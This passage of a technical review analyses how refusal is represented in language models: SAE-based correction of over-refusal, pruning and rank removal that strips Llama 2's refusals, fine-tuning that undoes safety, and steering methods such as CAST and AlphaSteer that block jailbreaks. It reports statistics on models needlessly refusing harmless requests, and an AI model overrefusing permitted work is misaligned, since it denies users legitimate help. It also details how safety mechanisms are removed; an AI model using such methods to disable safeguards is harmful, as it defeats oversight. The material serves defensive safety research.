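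Later work uses latents more selectively. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, studied harmless requests that begin with an expression of strong feeling. Such openings raised the rate of needless refusals from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen 3 8B. The correction takes four steps:

- Train a linear classifier to tell refused from answered requests, which gives a refusal direction.
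- Select the 32 latents whose decoder directions align best with it. Their span is the refusal subspace.
- Measure how much these latents change, on average, when the same request gains an emotional opening.
- Decode that average change into a vector and subtract a multiple of it while the model runs.

Needless refusals of emotional requests fell to 7.3% in both Llama and Qwen. The share of harmful requests answered stayed at 0% in Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen. General ability, measured by MMLU, rose from 58.4 to 60.3 in Llama and fell from 65.0 to 61.5 in Qwen, a far smaller drop than in Phi-3 Mini.

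These gains come partly from reducing over-refusal in general, not only from undoing the effect of emotion. Subtracting the measured change at its actual size lowered needless refusals in Llama by only 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for a random vector of the same length. The main results required a change 20 times as large in Llama and 10 times as large in Qwen. In Llama, this brought refusals well below the rate for neutral wording, which is further than undoing the effect of emotion would take them. The test was small, with 128 harmless requests per model.

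Miao and colleagues report that a single refusal direction at matched strength lowered Llama's rate only to 17.2%, and conclude that one direction can't capture the effect of emotion. However, their own method also subtracts one fixed vector. The subspace helps them choose a better vector, but the comparison doesn't show that the correction needs several dimensions.

### What the latents leave out

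Any part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from its latents. In the example with two entries, the activation (4.8, 1) would activate only the latent for (1, 0), and the decoder would return (4.8, 0). If refusal depended on the missing 1, no latent would represent it. O'Brien and colleagues added the missing part back after changing a latent. The SAE ablation that Joad and colleagues describe passes on only the reconstruction, so it both changes the latent and discards the missing part. This makes it harder to tell which of the two caused an effect.

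The set of latents also depends on the SAE. With only the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and lower thresholds, the request at (5, 0) would appear as 3.125 of each, since 3.125 × 1.6 = 5. One feature in the larger SAE would become two in the smaller one. So counting latents is no better than counting singular directions for finding the number of mechanisms. Researchers often can't compare several SAEs, because training them takes a lot of compute and public ones exist for few models and layers. Joad and colleagues found none for Qwen 7B, so they left that model out of this part of their study.

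Whether an intervention works can depend on the layer where it is applied. When Miao and colleagues applied their correction at the selected layer of Qwen 3 8B, needless refusals fell to 7.3%. At an adjacent layer they fell only to 13.0%, and at the final layer they rose slightly, to 24.5%.

Some active latents may have no effect on refusal, and a search based on activity could also miss latents that matter. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and others (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. Such features would score zero on ordinary prompts.

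## Do the weights contain a part that serves only safety?

Refusal directions and SAE latents describe activations, but later fine-tuning alters the weights. If a small part of the weights served only safety, developers could freeze that part and let customers retrain the rest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that the chat versions of Llama 2 contain something close to this. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* and found no evidence of one. The two teams altered different things and chose their directions in different ways, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

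### Ranking a layer's output directions

Applying SVD to a weight matrix W ranks directions by how much W would stretch an input along them, even if the model never receives such an input. Wei and colleagues wanted to know which directions a layer uses when the model refuses, so they developed ActSVD. They recorded the activations entering a layer while the model processed a set of replies, made them the columns of a matrix X, and applied SVD to the layer's outputs, WX.

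Suppose W multiplies the first entry of its input by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Ordinary SVD ranks the first direction highest. But if real inputs look like (0.01, 5), the outputs look like (0.1, 5), so ActSVD ranks the second direction highest.

Let the columns of U be the k leading output directions. The matrix Π = UUᵀ projects onto the subspace they span, and ΠW is the rank-k matrix whose outputs on this data come closest to those of W. Wei and colleagues call the pieces u₁u₁ᵀW, u₂u₂ᵀW and so on the "ranks" of the matrix. When researchers write directional ablation into the weights, they subtract a piece of the same form, replacing W with W − r rᵀW, where r is the refusal direction.

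The leading directions that ActSVD finds on refusals reflect everything the model does while it refuses, including writing grammatical English. Removing only the top safety rank in Llama 2 7B lowered its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding from 0.58 to 0.38. Three of the tests offer two answers and three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. ActSVD doesn't subtract the average output first, so its top direction may largely capture what the layer's outputs have in common on any text.

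### Separating safety from utility

To find the ranks that serve safety alone, the researchers ran ActSVD twice. The safety data consisted of harmful instructions with replies that declined them, and the utility data of ordinary instructions with their answers. They then combined the two projections:

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

The factors act from right to left:

- W computes the layer's output.
- Πˢ keeps only the part of the output that lies in the leading safety directions.
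- I − Πᵘ removes from this part whatever lies in the leading utility directions.

The researchers subtracted the resulting matrix, ΔW, from the original matrix, W. If the model then stops refusing but still performs about as well on ordinary tasks, ΔW contained something the model needs for safety but for little else.

For example, suppose the only leading safety direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the only leading utility direction is (1, 0, 0), and a harmful request produces the output (5, 5, 2). Πˢ keeps (4.2, 5.6, 0), and I − Πᵘ reduces this to (0, 5.6, 0). Subtracting that from the output leaves (5, −0.6, 2). The first entry, which utility depends on, is still 5. Subtracting the whole safety part would have reduced it to 0.8.

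The formula can change ordinary outputs even though it protects the utility directions. Suppose an ordinary request produces (5, 0, 0), which lies entirely in the utility direction but has a component of 3 along the safety direction. Πˢ keeps (1.8, 2.4, 0), and I − Πᵘ reduces this to (0, 2.4, 0), so the altered layer returns (5, −2.4, 0). The null-space constraint described earlier, ΔW K = 0, would have left this output unchanged. The side effect disappears only when the safety and utility directions are perpendicular, so researchers have to measure whether the edit preserves other abilities.

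### What happened in Llama 2

Wei and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. They built the safety data from 420 harmful instructions in the AdvBench benchmark and kept another 100 for testing. They took the utility data from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and filtered out anything related to safety. For each calculation, they sampled 128 pairs of prompts and replies.

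They measured attack success under three conditions: plain requests with Llama 2's system prompt, requests with an adversarial suffix, and repeated sampling with more random word choice, where one successful reply out of five counted as a success. The last two omitted the system prompt. The next table summarises the five best combinations of safety and utility ranks they list for each model.

| Model after removal | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Repeated sampling | Accuracy on six tests |
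|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (all five) | 65–71% | 97–100% | 88–94% | 0.57–0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B (four of five) | 30–41% | 97–99% | 88–91% | 0.60–0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B (the fifth) | 91% | 100% | 95% | 0.52 |

The edits had a rank below 100 out of 4,096 in the smaller, 7B model and at most 120 out of 5,120 in the larger one, or about 2.5% in both. These figures are upper limits, and some edits to the 7B model with a rank of at most 6 worked about as well as those with a rank of up to 96.

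The researchers' summary, that attack success rose from 0 to over 90% with utility largely unaffected, oversimplifies the results of removing ranks. Where accuracy held up, the 7B model still refused about a third of plain requests and the 13B model more than half. Attack success exceeded 90% only in adversarial conditions or, in the 13B model, when accuracy fell to 0.52. Removing individual weights instead raised attack success to 92% on plain requests in the 7B model, but accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Guessing scores about 0.375, so the model lost about a third of its accuracy above chance.

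The researchers detected refusals by phrase matching, which adds to the uncertainty because incoherent text from a damaged model counts as a successful attack. The six tests might not reveal such damage because they are multiple-choice and don't require the model to write anything.

Even so, separating safety from utility did much to preserve accuracy. Removing the top safety rank by itself reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, while edits that avoided the leading utility directions kept it near its original level and still suppressed most refusals of plain requests in the 7B model. Conversely, removing the ranks that contributed least to refusals made the 7B model somewhat more resistant to repeated sampling.

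### Freezing the important weights

If fine-tuning can undo safety only by changing the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should prevent that. Wei and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss on refusals, froze the weights with the largest estimates, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. Earlier work had found that even harmless data like this can weaken refusals.

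| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when there were very few fine-tuning examples but barely helped otherwise, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. The experiment shows that changes to the unfrozen weights are enough to undo refusals, but it doesn't identify such a route.

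They didn't run the same test on ranks, because they had no easy way to freeze a rank with their projection matrices. Published results on freezing disagree. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers in which freezing whole layers or neurons did preserve safety during fine-tuning.

### Subspaces taken from weight differences

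Ponkshe and colleagues studied the difference between aligned weights W_A and base weights W₀, Δ_A = W_A − W₀, which contains everything that safety training changed. Several defences, including Safe LoRA, assume that the leading directions of this difference, or a similar one, form a safety subspace. This assumption is doubtful because the training that produces a chat model also teaches it to follow instructions. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned the base models only on safe replies, which gave a more specific difference, Δ_S.

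They applied SVD to each difference and took the k leading output directions as the candidate subspace, with projection matrix P. Then they fine-tuned the aligned or safety-tuned model on a new task. This produced a further weight change Δ_T, which they split in two:

parallel part = P Δ_T

orthogonal part = (I − P) Δ_T

Adding only the parallel part to the model keeps the changes that the new training made within the candidate subspace, while adding only the orthogonal part keeps all the other changes. If the subspace is specific to safety, harmful training should depend on the parallel part much more than useful training does, and discarding that part should block the harm without affecting the useful learning.

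Any subspace will contain part of an update, so the comparison needs controls. The researchers used randomly selected directions from the same weight difference and the leading directions of a random matrix of the same shape.

The five models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 in sizes of about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The team used 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA for useful training and 4,000 unsafe replies from BeaverTails for harmful training. They measured usefulness as accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K. A language model rated the harmfulness of replies to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, which avoids the problems of phrase matching.

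### Useful and harmful learning in the same directions

The first experiment kept only the parallel part. To see how much of each update it contained, the researchers computed the energy-kept ratio:

energy kept = (squared size of P Δ_T) ÷ (squared size of Δ_T)

The squared size of a matrix is the sum of the squares of its entries. If an update has a squared size of 25 and its parallel part has a squared size of 9, the ratio is 9/25, or 36%. A random subspace with half of all output directions would keep about 50% of the update's squared size on average.

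The ratio grew in proportion to the number of directions, both for useful and harmful updates and for all three kinds of subspace. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the leading alignment directions.

The effects on behaviour were less even. Fine-tuning on maths raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 0.20 to 0.30. With only the parallel part in the leading half of the directions, accuracy was 0.26, so the model kept 60% of the gain. Calculating the same share for the rise in harmfulness allows a comparison between the two kinds of training:

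| Aligned model | Maths gain kept, leading half | Maths gain kept, random half | Rise in harm kept, leading half | Rise in harm kept, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

In the random-matrix control, the leading directions in all five models accounted for more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the leading directions strongly affects behaviour, whatever the model is learning.

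They describe the two effects as symmetrical, but the effects in the table appear unequal. The advantage over random directions is 9 to 15 percentage points for maths and 13 to 34 for harm, and in four of the five models it is clearly larger for harm. The leading alignment directions may therefore matter more to safety than to arithmetic, even though they affect both. The comparison is rough because the maths gain in Qwen 2.5 7B was only 7 points, so rounding could shift its percentages considerably, and because equal steps on a five-point harm scale may not represent equal changes in behaviour.

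The absence of a safety subspace in Δ_S is weaker evidence than the results for Δ_A, because the safety-tuned models were not very safe. Llama 2 7B had a harm score of 4.27 as a base model, 3.54 after safety tuning and 1.74 in Meta's own chat version. Δ_S is the more specific difference, which should have made a safety subspace easier to find, but it achieves so little of the chat version's safety that it is a weak candidate for containing the same safety mechanism.

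### Filtering a contaminated update

A company that fine-tunes a model may have a few harmful examples mixed into otherwise useful data. The second experiment simulated this with a dataset that was 80% maths and 20% harmful replies. Training on it raised Llama 2 7B's harm score from 1.74 to 3.08, compared with 3.41 after purely harmful training, and raised its maths accuracy to 0.30.

They then removed the parallel part of the update and kept the orthogonal part. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy both fell. Removing the leading alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but it reduced maths accuracy faster. The supposed safety subspace was therefore a somewhat worse filter than a random subspace.

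The team's results for keeping the leading directions instead show the same entanglement. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the full contaminated update gave a maths accuracy of 0.73 and a harm score of 1.99. Keeping only the part of the update parallel to the leading half of the directions lowered these to 0.65 and 1.69, while using a random half lowered them to 0.64 and 1.57.

Neither a loss of general competence nor a tendency to refuse everything seems to explain why harmfulness fell in the two smaller Qwen models. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU stayed at about 61–62% in one and 64–65% in the other, and the models refused at most 6% of harmless requests. Restricting the projection to a single layer didn't produce a clean separation either, in any of the ten layers tested in the smallest Qwen model. The pattern also held in a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose safety training used only preference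 optimisation.

### Measuring the overlap between subspaces

These experiments leave open whether a safety subspace exists somewhere other than in the leading directions of Δ_A or Δ_S. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. For each update they took the leading output directions up to its effective rank at a chosen threshold. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, of dimensions k₁ and k₂, the mode subspace overlap is

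overlap = (squared size of Q₁ᵀQ₂) ÷ (the smaller of k₁ and k₂)

The overlap measure is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide or one contains the other. Wei and colleagues had used the same measure to compare the safety and utility outputs of Llama 2 7B, with 100 directions for each. They found less overlap in MLP layers than in attention layers.

Two random subspaces also overlap a little. In a space of d dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/d of the squared length of any unit vector. For two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the expected overlap is

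100 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 2.4%

An overlap of 10% would therefore be about four times the chance level. If each subspace had 2,048 dimensions, the chance level would be 50%, so an overlap of 52% would mean little. When the subspaces differ in dimension, the larger one determines the chance level.

If harmful fine-tuning undoes safety by reversing what safety training did, the harmful update and the alignment update should share more directions than other pairs of updates do. The harmful and alignment updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model, although all pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, and the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the safety-tuned models.

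Part of this could come from how the researchers produced the updates. The useful and harmful updates were both short fine-tuning runs from the same aligned model with the same settings, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training. The two short runs might share directions for that reason alone. That explanation doesn't work for the safety-tuned models, where the two most similar updates started from different weights.

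The measure also compares only output directions, so it can miss differences in which inputs activate an update. For example, suppose two rank-1 updates, u v₁ᵀ and u v₂ᵀ, have the same output direction u, but v₁ responds only to harmful requests and v₂ only to maths problems. Their overlap is 1, yet neither update affects the other's prompts. A part of the weights could therefore be specific to safety because of the inputs that activate it, even if it shares its output directions with other parts. The projections in the first two experiments also act only on outputs. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a defence that instead builds a null space from harmful prompts, so these negative results don't apply to it directly.

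### The same comparison for activations

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for separate safety regions in activations. They gave models 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, then compared the leading subspaces of the resulting activations. The subspaces for the two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the maths problems. Replacing the maths problems with harmless prompts written to test refusal did not change this result in the Qwen model where they tried it.

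This is compatible with the evidence for refusal directions, because the overlap measure is too coarse to detect one. Suppose the activations on harmful and harmless prompts each occupy 100 leading dimensions and share 99 of them, and the one direction unique to the harmful set controls refusal. The overlap is 99%, but ablating that direction would stop the model from refusing. A refusal direction might also account for too little of the activations' squared size to be among the leading directions.

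The researchers regard their results as compatible with findings from steering and ablation, and they accept that a particular model can have directions that strongly affect refusal. They reject the stronger claim that these directions form a subspace that encodes only safety and stays valid as training changes the weights. For activations, they mainly argue that steering experiments never established this claim, and their own comparison of activations adds little support for rejecting it.

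### Necessary, exclusive and unavoidable

The results from 2024 and 2025 bear on different claims about a set of ranks:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The ranks are necessary for safety. | The model still refuses normally after they are gone. |
| They are exclusive to safety. | Other abilities suffer when they are gone. |
| They are unavoidable for harmful training. | An update that leaves them alone still makes the model harmful. |

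None of these claims implies either of the others. Suppose the second entry of a layer's output is a refusal signal, the third is a compliance signal, and the model refuses whenever the second is larger than the third. A harmful request produces (0, 4, 1), so the model refuses. Setting the second entry to zero gives (0, 0, 1), and the model answers, so the second direction is necessary for this refusal. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the compliance signal to 5. The output becomes (0, 4, 5), and the model answers even though the refusal signal is intact. Freezing the second direction, or filtering it out of the update, would not have prevented this. The direction is exclusive to safety only if later layers use it for nothing else. If they also use it to dispute false premises, removing it will make the model less truthful as well.

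Wei and colleagues have good evidence that a small set of ranks is necessary for much, but not all, of Llama 2's refusal behaviour. Their evidence that these ranks serve only safety is weaker. The ranks contribute little to scores on six multiple-choice tests, but those tests cover a narrow range of abilities, and the formula for ΔW can disturb ordinary outputs. Their own freezing experiment suggests that the third claim is false for individual weights.

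Ponkshe and colleagues never removed anything from the aligned model's existing weights, so their experiments can't refute the claim of necessity. The experiments do show that the leading directions of Δ_A are not exclusive to safety, since useful learning also depends on them. They also show that harmful updates don't have to pass through these directions. If they did, removing the directions from the updates should have reduced harmfulness much faster than removing random directions did.

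The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they agree on whether fine-tuning must change the safety-critical part of a model. Both teams tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, so differences between models can't explain the apparent conflict. But the teams examined different directions. ActSVD selects the directions that a layer uses when the model refuses, while SVD of a weight difference selects the directions that training changed most. Neither team measured how much the two sets overlap. A direct test would isolate ranks with ActSVD and then filter a contaminated update with the orthogonal projection, which could also avoid the difficulty of freezing a rank.

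Some later descriptions go further than this evidence. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), for example, cites both lines of work and concludes that safety is distributed across directions, ranks and subspaces. But safety can be entangled with general abilities without being distributed. The top safety rank in Llama 2 7B is only a single direction in each matrix, yet removing it ruined the model's general abilities.

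### Does the location depend on the data?

A part of the weights that really served safety should turn up whichever harmful requests researchers use to look for it. Li and colleagues checked this for several methods, including the scores for individual weights that Wei and colleagues had used, but not ActSVD. They repeated each search with ten datasets of harmful requests and measured the agreement as

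intersection over union = (weights found with all ten datasets) ÷ (weights found with at least one)

For the two weight-level scores, the result ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Removing the weights that were also important for utility lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.37. The paper concludes that current methods fail to identify a stable safety region, and that one may not exist.

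The figures are compatible with a substantial common core, because agreement among ten sets is a strict requirement. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically no weights common to all of them. In one setting, the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B gave an overlap of 0.29. The common core would then make up 80% of each set if all the remaining weights were unique to one dataset, or about 31% if nearly all of them appeared in nine of the ten sets. Both are substantial shares. But the drop after removing utility weights suggests that much of this core also serves other purposes, which counts against the idea that it serves only safety.

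The overlap was also larger between datasets on similar subjects. For the weight-level scores, overlap correlated with subject similarity at 0.51 to 0.77, so part of what these methods locate probably relates to the topics of the requests.

### Weights that produce harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the 2024 study, looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, rather than those it needs to refuse. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5. They scored each weight by its contribution to harmful answers, excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining top scorers to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights. The models then produced far less harmful content, even when the researchers bypassed refusal,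 and their performance on most of a broad set of tests barely changed.

Removing weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. The same method could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly, so it does not produce this separation for every ability. Across successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B, the separation persisted without refusal only from preference optimisation onwards. Safety training therefore seems to reorganise more than the refusal mechanism.

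Even these weights are not fully exclusive to one function. After their removal, performance fell most on instruction-following, and the models refused more harmless questions about finance. Orgad and colleagues also state that they have shown the weights are necessary but have not shown they are sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights stops working. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so training could compensate for the lost weights in these newer models too.

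The contrast with the negative results on subspaces may arise partly because the methods test for different kinds of structure. A small set of weights need not form a low-rank matrix. For example, if all the diagonal entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are non-zero and the rest are zero, only 0.024% of its entries are non-zero, but it has the full rank of 4,096. Safety-related behaviour could therefore depend on very few weights that no small subspace of output directions would capture.

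## Can refusal be strengthened without changing answers to harmless requests?

Adding a refusal direction to a model's activations can block many jailbreaks without retraining, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) lists three remedies: refining the direction, steering only under certain conditions, and restricting the steering to a null space. The null-space approach is the most promising because it has a mathematical guarantee for a sample of harmless prompts. In practice the guarantee is approximate, and independent tests have found larger side effects than its developers reported.

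### Why steering every prompt causes over-refusal

Steering replaces each activation h with h + αr, whatever the prompt. Suppose a model refuses when the amount of r in an activation exceeds 5. A jailbreak has lowered a harmful request to 4, and a harmless question about computer security is at 4.5. Any α large enough to make the model refuse the harmful request also makes it refuse the question, because both rise by the same amount and the question started higher.

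In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They took the difference in mean activations between harmful prompts that a model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, then added this vector to the model's activations on every input. Llama rejected every jailbreak in the test, but the share of harmless XSTest questions that it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Gemma's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 79% to zero.

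### A refined vector or a switch

The first remedy is to find a better vector. A 2024 method called Surgical, for example, separates the components behind false refusals from those behind true ones. The refined vector still acts on every prompt, so the method's success depends on the vector having little effect on answers to harmless prompts. When Sheng and colleagues tested Surgical, the share of XSTest questions answered rose from 82.0% to 87.6% in Gemma but fell from 92.4% to 62.0% in Llama.

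Conditional steering leaves the vector alone and adds a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method of this kind, known as CAST. It uses a refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt:

h′ = h + f αv

The switch f is 1 if the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. At some layers, f is instead 1 when the similarity is below θ. A search over labelled prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison.

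To build a condition vector for harmfulness, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with an ordinary instruction from the Alpaca dataset. This vector separates harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions, but it may classify other harmless prompts as harmful. In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, CAST reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems to zero in all three models. They examined the cause in Llama, where most of the problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal.

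Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, also found that CAST's threshold flagged many harmless maths questions in Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed averaging the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction over all layers, and steering only when the average is above zero. In their own comparison, this method separated maths questions from harmful prompts more consistently.

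The failure on maths can be avoided. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) implemented CAST with their own training prompts and validation set. Accuracy on MMLU, which includes mathematics, fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points in four models. How well a switch works therefore depends heavily on the prompts used to set it.

### Deriving AlphaSteer

AlphaSteer computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

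h′ = h + αΔh

Each steered layer has its own square matrix Δ. Ideally, Δh is zero for a harmless prompt and equals the refusal vector r for a harmful one. Finding such a matrix takes three steps.

**Protecting harmless activations.** Let the columns of H_b be the activations at the last token of many harmless prompts. Steering leaves all of them unchanged if

ΔH_b = 0

This is the null-space condition ΔW K = 0 again, now applied to a steering matrix instead of a change in the model's weights.

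**Building the projection.** H_b has a column for each of about 14,000 prompts, so it is easier to work with H_bH_bᵀ, which has only as many rows and columns as an activation has entries. The two matrices have the same null space. If vᵀH_b = 0, then vᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0 as well. Conversely, if vᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0, then

vᵀH_bH_bᵀv = (squared length of H_bᵀv) = 0

and so vᵀH_b = 0. SVD now gives

H_bH_bᵀ = UΛUᵀ

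The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, called eigenvalues, show how much of each direction the harmless activations contain, squared and added up over all prompts. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that none of them contains. Collecting the directions with zero eigenvalues in a matrix Û gives the projection

P = ÛÛᵀ

Ph is the part of an activation h that lies outside the space spanned by the sampled harmless activations, so PH_b = 0. Any Δ of the form Δ̃P therefore satisfies the first condition, because ΔH_b = Δ̃PH_b = 0.

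**Fitting the refusal vector.** Let the columns of H_m be activations from harmful prompts, and let R contain one copy of r for each of them. Δ̃ should bring Δ̃PH_m close to R without becoming very large. Ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on size, balances these aims by minimising

(squared size of Δ̃PH_m − R) + γ × (squared size of Δ̃P)

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. P is symmetric and P² = P, so setting the derivative to zero gives

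Δ̃(PH_mH_mᵀP + γP) = RH_mᵀP

The solution is

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀP (PH_mH_mᵀP + γP)⁺

The superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is non-zero and returns zero in the others. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist here because P removes some directions. The formula needs no gradient descent. For Llama, computing the steering matrices took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes to fine-tune the model to refuse using the same amount of data.

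The solution also has a simple structure. Every column of R is r, so Δ has rank 1 and can be written as rqᵀ for some vector q. AlphaSteer therefore always adds a multiple of the same refusal vector:

h′ = h + α(qᵀh)r

CAST adds either a fixed multiple of its vector or nothing, whereas AlphaSteer adds its vector in proportion to qᵀh, where h is the activation. The null-space constraint makes q perpendicular to the sampled harmless activations, so AlphaSteer leaves those activations unchanged.

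The null-space technique comes from *AlphaEdit* (2024), a method for changing facts stored in a model's weights without disturbing the rest of its knowledge. AlphaSteer reuses the construction of P, including the shortcut of computing it from H_bH_bᵀ and treating small eigenvalues as zero. It applies these steps to activations during generation and adds the regression onto a refusal vector. Three researchers worked on both papers.

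### An example in three dimensions

Suppose activations have three entries and the sampled harmless ones use only the first two. P then keeps the third entry and sets the others to zero. A harmful prompt produces

h = (2, 1, 4), so Ph = (0, 0, 4)

With no penalty, the matrix that sends this activation exactly to r is Δ = rqᵀ with q = (0, 0, 0.25), because qᵀh = 0.25 × 4 = 1. Any harmless activation of the form (a, b, 0) gives qᵀh = 0, so it is unchanged.

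A new harmless prompt produces (1, 1, 0.4), with a small third entry that the sampled activations lacked. Its dose is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so steering adds 0.1r. The guarantee holds exactly for the sampled activations, but for new ones only to the extent that they lie in the space spanned by the sample.

A penalty of γ = 4 weakens the steering. The regression now divides by 4² + 4 = 20 instead of 4² = 16, which gives q = (0, 0, 4/20) = (0, 0, 0.2). The harmful activation receives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of r, and the new harmless one receives 0.08.

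The benefit of the penalty is clearer if the harmful activation is (2, 1, 0.1), which lies almost entirely in the harmless space. Without a penalty, sending it to r requires q = (0, 0, 10), and the harmless activation (1, 1, 0.4) then receives 4r. With γ = 4, the third entry of q is 0.1 ÷ 4.01, or about 0.025. The harmless activation then receives only 0.01r, but the harmful one receives almost nothing, 0.0025r. The penalty prevents the matrix from amplifying small components outside the harmless space, including those that come from harmful requests.

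### Results on jailbreaks and ordinary tasks

Sheng and colleagues took the harmless activations mainly from Alpaca and from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline requests, and added 900 maths problems. They used 2,000 harmful prompts for the regression. They tested the method on seven families of jailbreaks (AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG, Jailbroken, PAIR and ReNeLLM), each applied to 100 harmful questions. They state that the training prompts included none of these families or questions.

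GPT-4o judged whether each reply refused the request. The utility score averages four results: the share of harmless XSTest questions answered, the win rate against the unaltered model on general instructions, and accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems. The baselines include Jailbreak Antidote, which adjusts activations along a refined safety direction, and Circuit Breaker, which trains the model to interrupt harmful outputs.

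| Method | Llama: jailbreaks rejected | Llama: utility | Qwen: jailbreaks rejected | Qwen: utility | Gemma: jailbreaks rejected | Gemma: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 67 | 21% | 78 | 25% | 64 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 29 | 100% | 20 | 99% | 2 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77% | 64 | 47% | 64 | 30% | 53 |
| Surgical | 83% | 59 | 80% | 53 | 34% | 59 |
| CAST | 83% | 30 | 67% | 30 | 73% | 25 |
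| Circuit Breaker | 84% | 44 | 87% | 34 | 70% | 58 |
| AlphaSteer | 93% | 67 | 97% | 76 | 98% | 62 |

The rejection rates here are averages calculated from the published figures for the seven families, because several of the paper's printed averages don't match their rows. With AlphaSteer, the share of XSTest questions the models answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Maths accuracy changed by at most three points in either direction, which is within the noise for 100 problems.

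AlphaSteer also did better than fine-tuning Llama to refuse. The fine-tuned model rejected 69% of the jailbreaks and had a utility score of 57. Replacing AlphaSteer's linear map with a small neural network left the rejection rate about the same, at 93%, but the model answered only 64% of harmless XSTest questions. In two smaller Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, AlphaSteer raised rejection rates from around 60% to above 90% and lowered utility by less than two points.

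The comparison may make AlphaSteer look better than it is. CAST's utility scores depend largely on its failure on maths, which another implementation avoided. The judge could choose only between "reject" and "jailbreak", so it may have counted some incoherent replies as rejections. Applying the refusal vector on every prompt has a rejection rate of 100%, but one published reply from Llama under that method was gibberish.

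### Choosing what counts as zero

The derivation assumes that some eigenvalues of H_bH_bᵀ are exactly zero. Random variation should rule this out in a sample of 14,000 prompts, and the exact null space would then contain only the zero vector. P would be zero and the method would do nothing. In the measured data the eigenvalues fall steeply and approach zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat a share p of them, starting from the smallest, as if they were zero. They used a p of 60% for most experiments and tried other values in Llama:

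| Share of eigenvalues treated as zero | Jailbreaks rejected | Utility score | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 67.4 | 92.8% |
| 30% | 92% | 67.3 | 92.4% |
| 60% | 93% | 67.3 | 91.2% |
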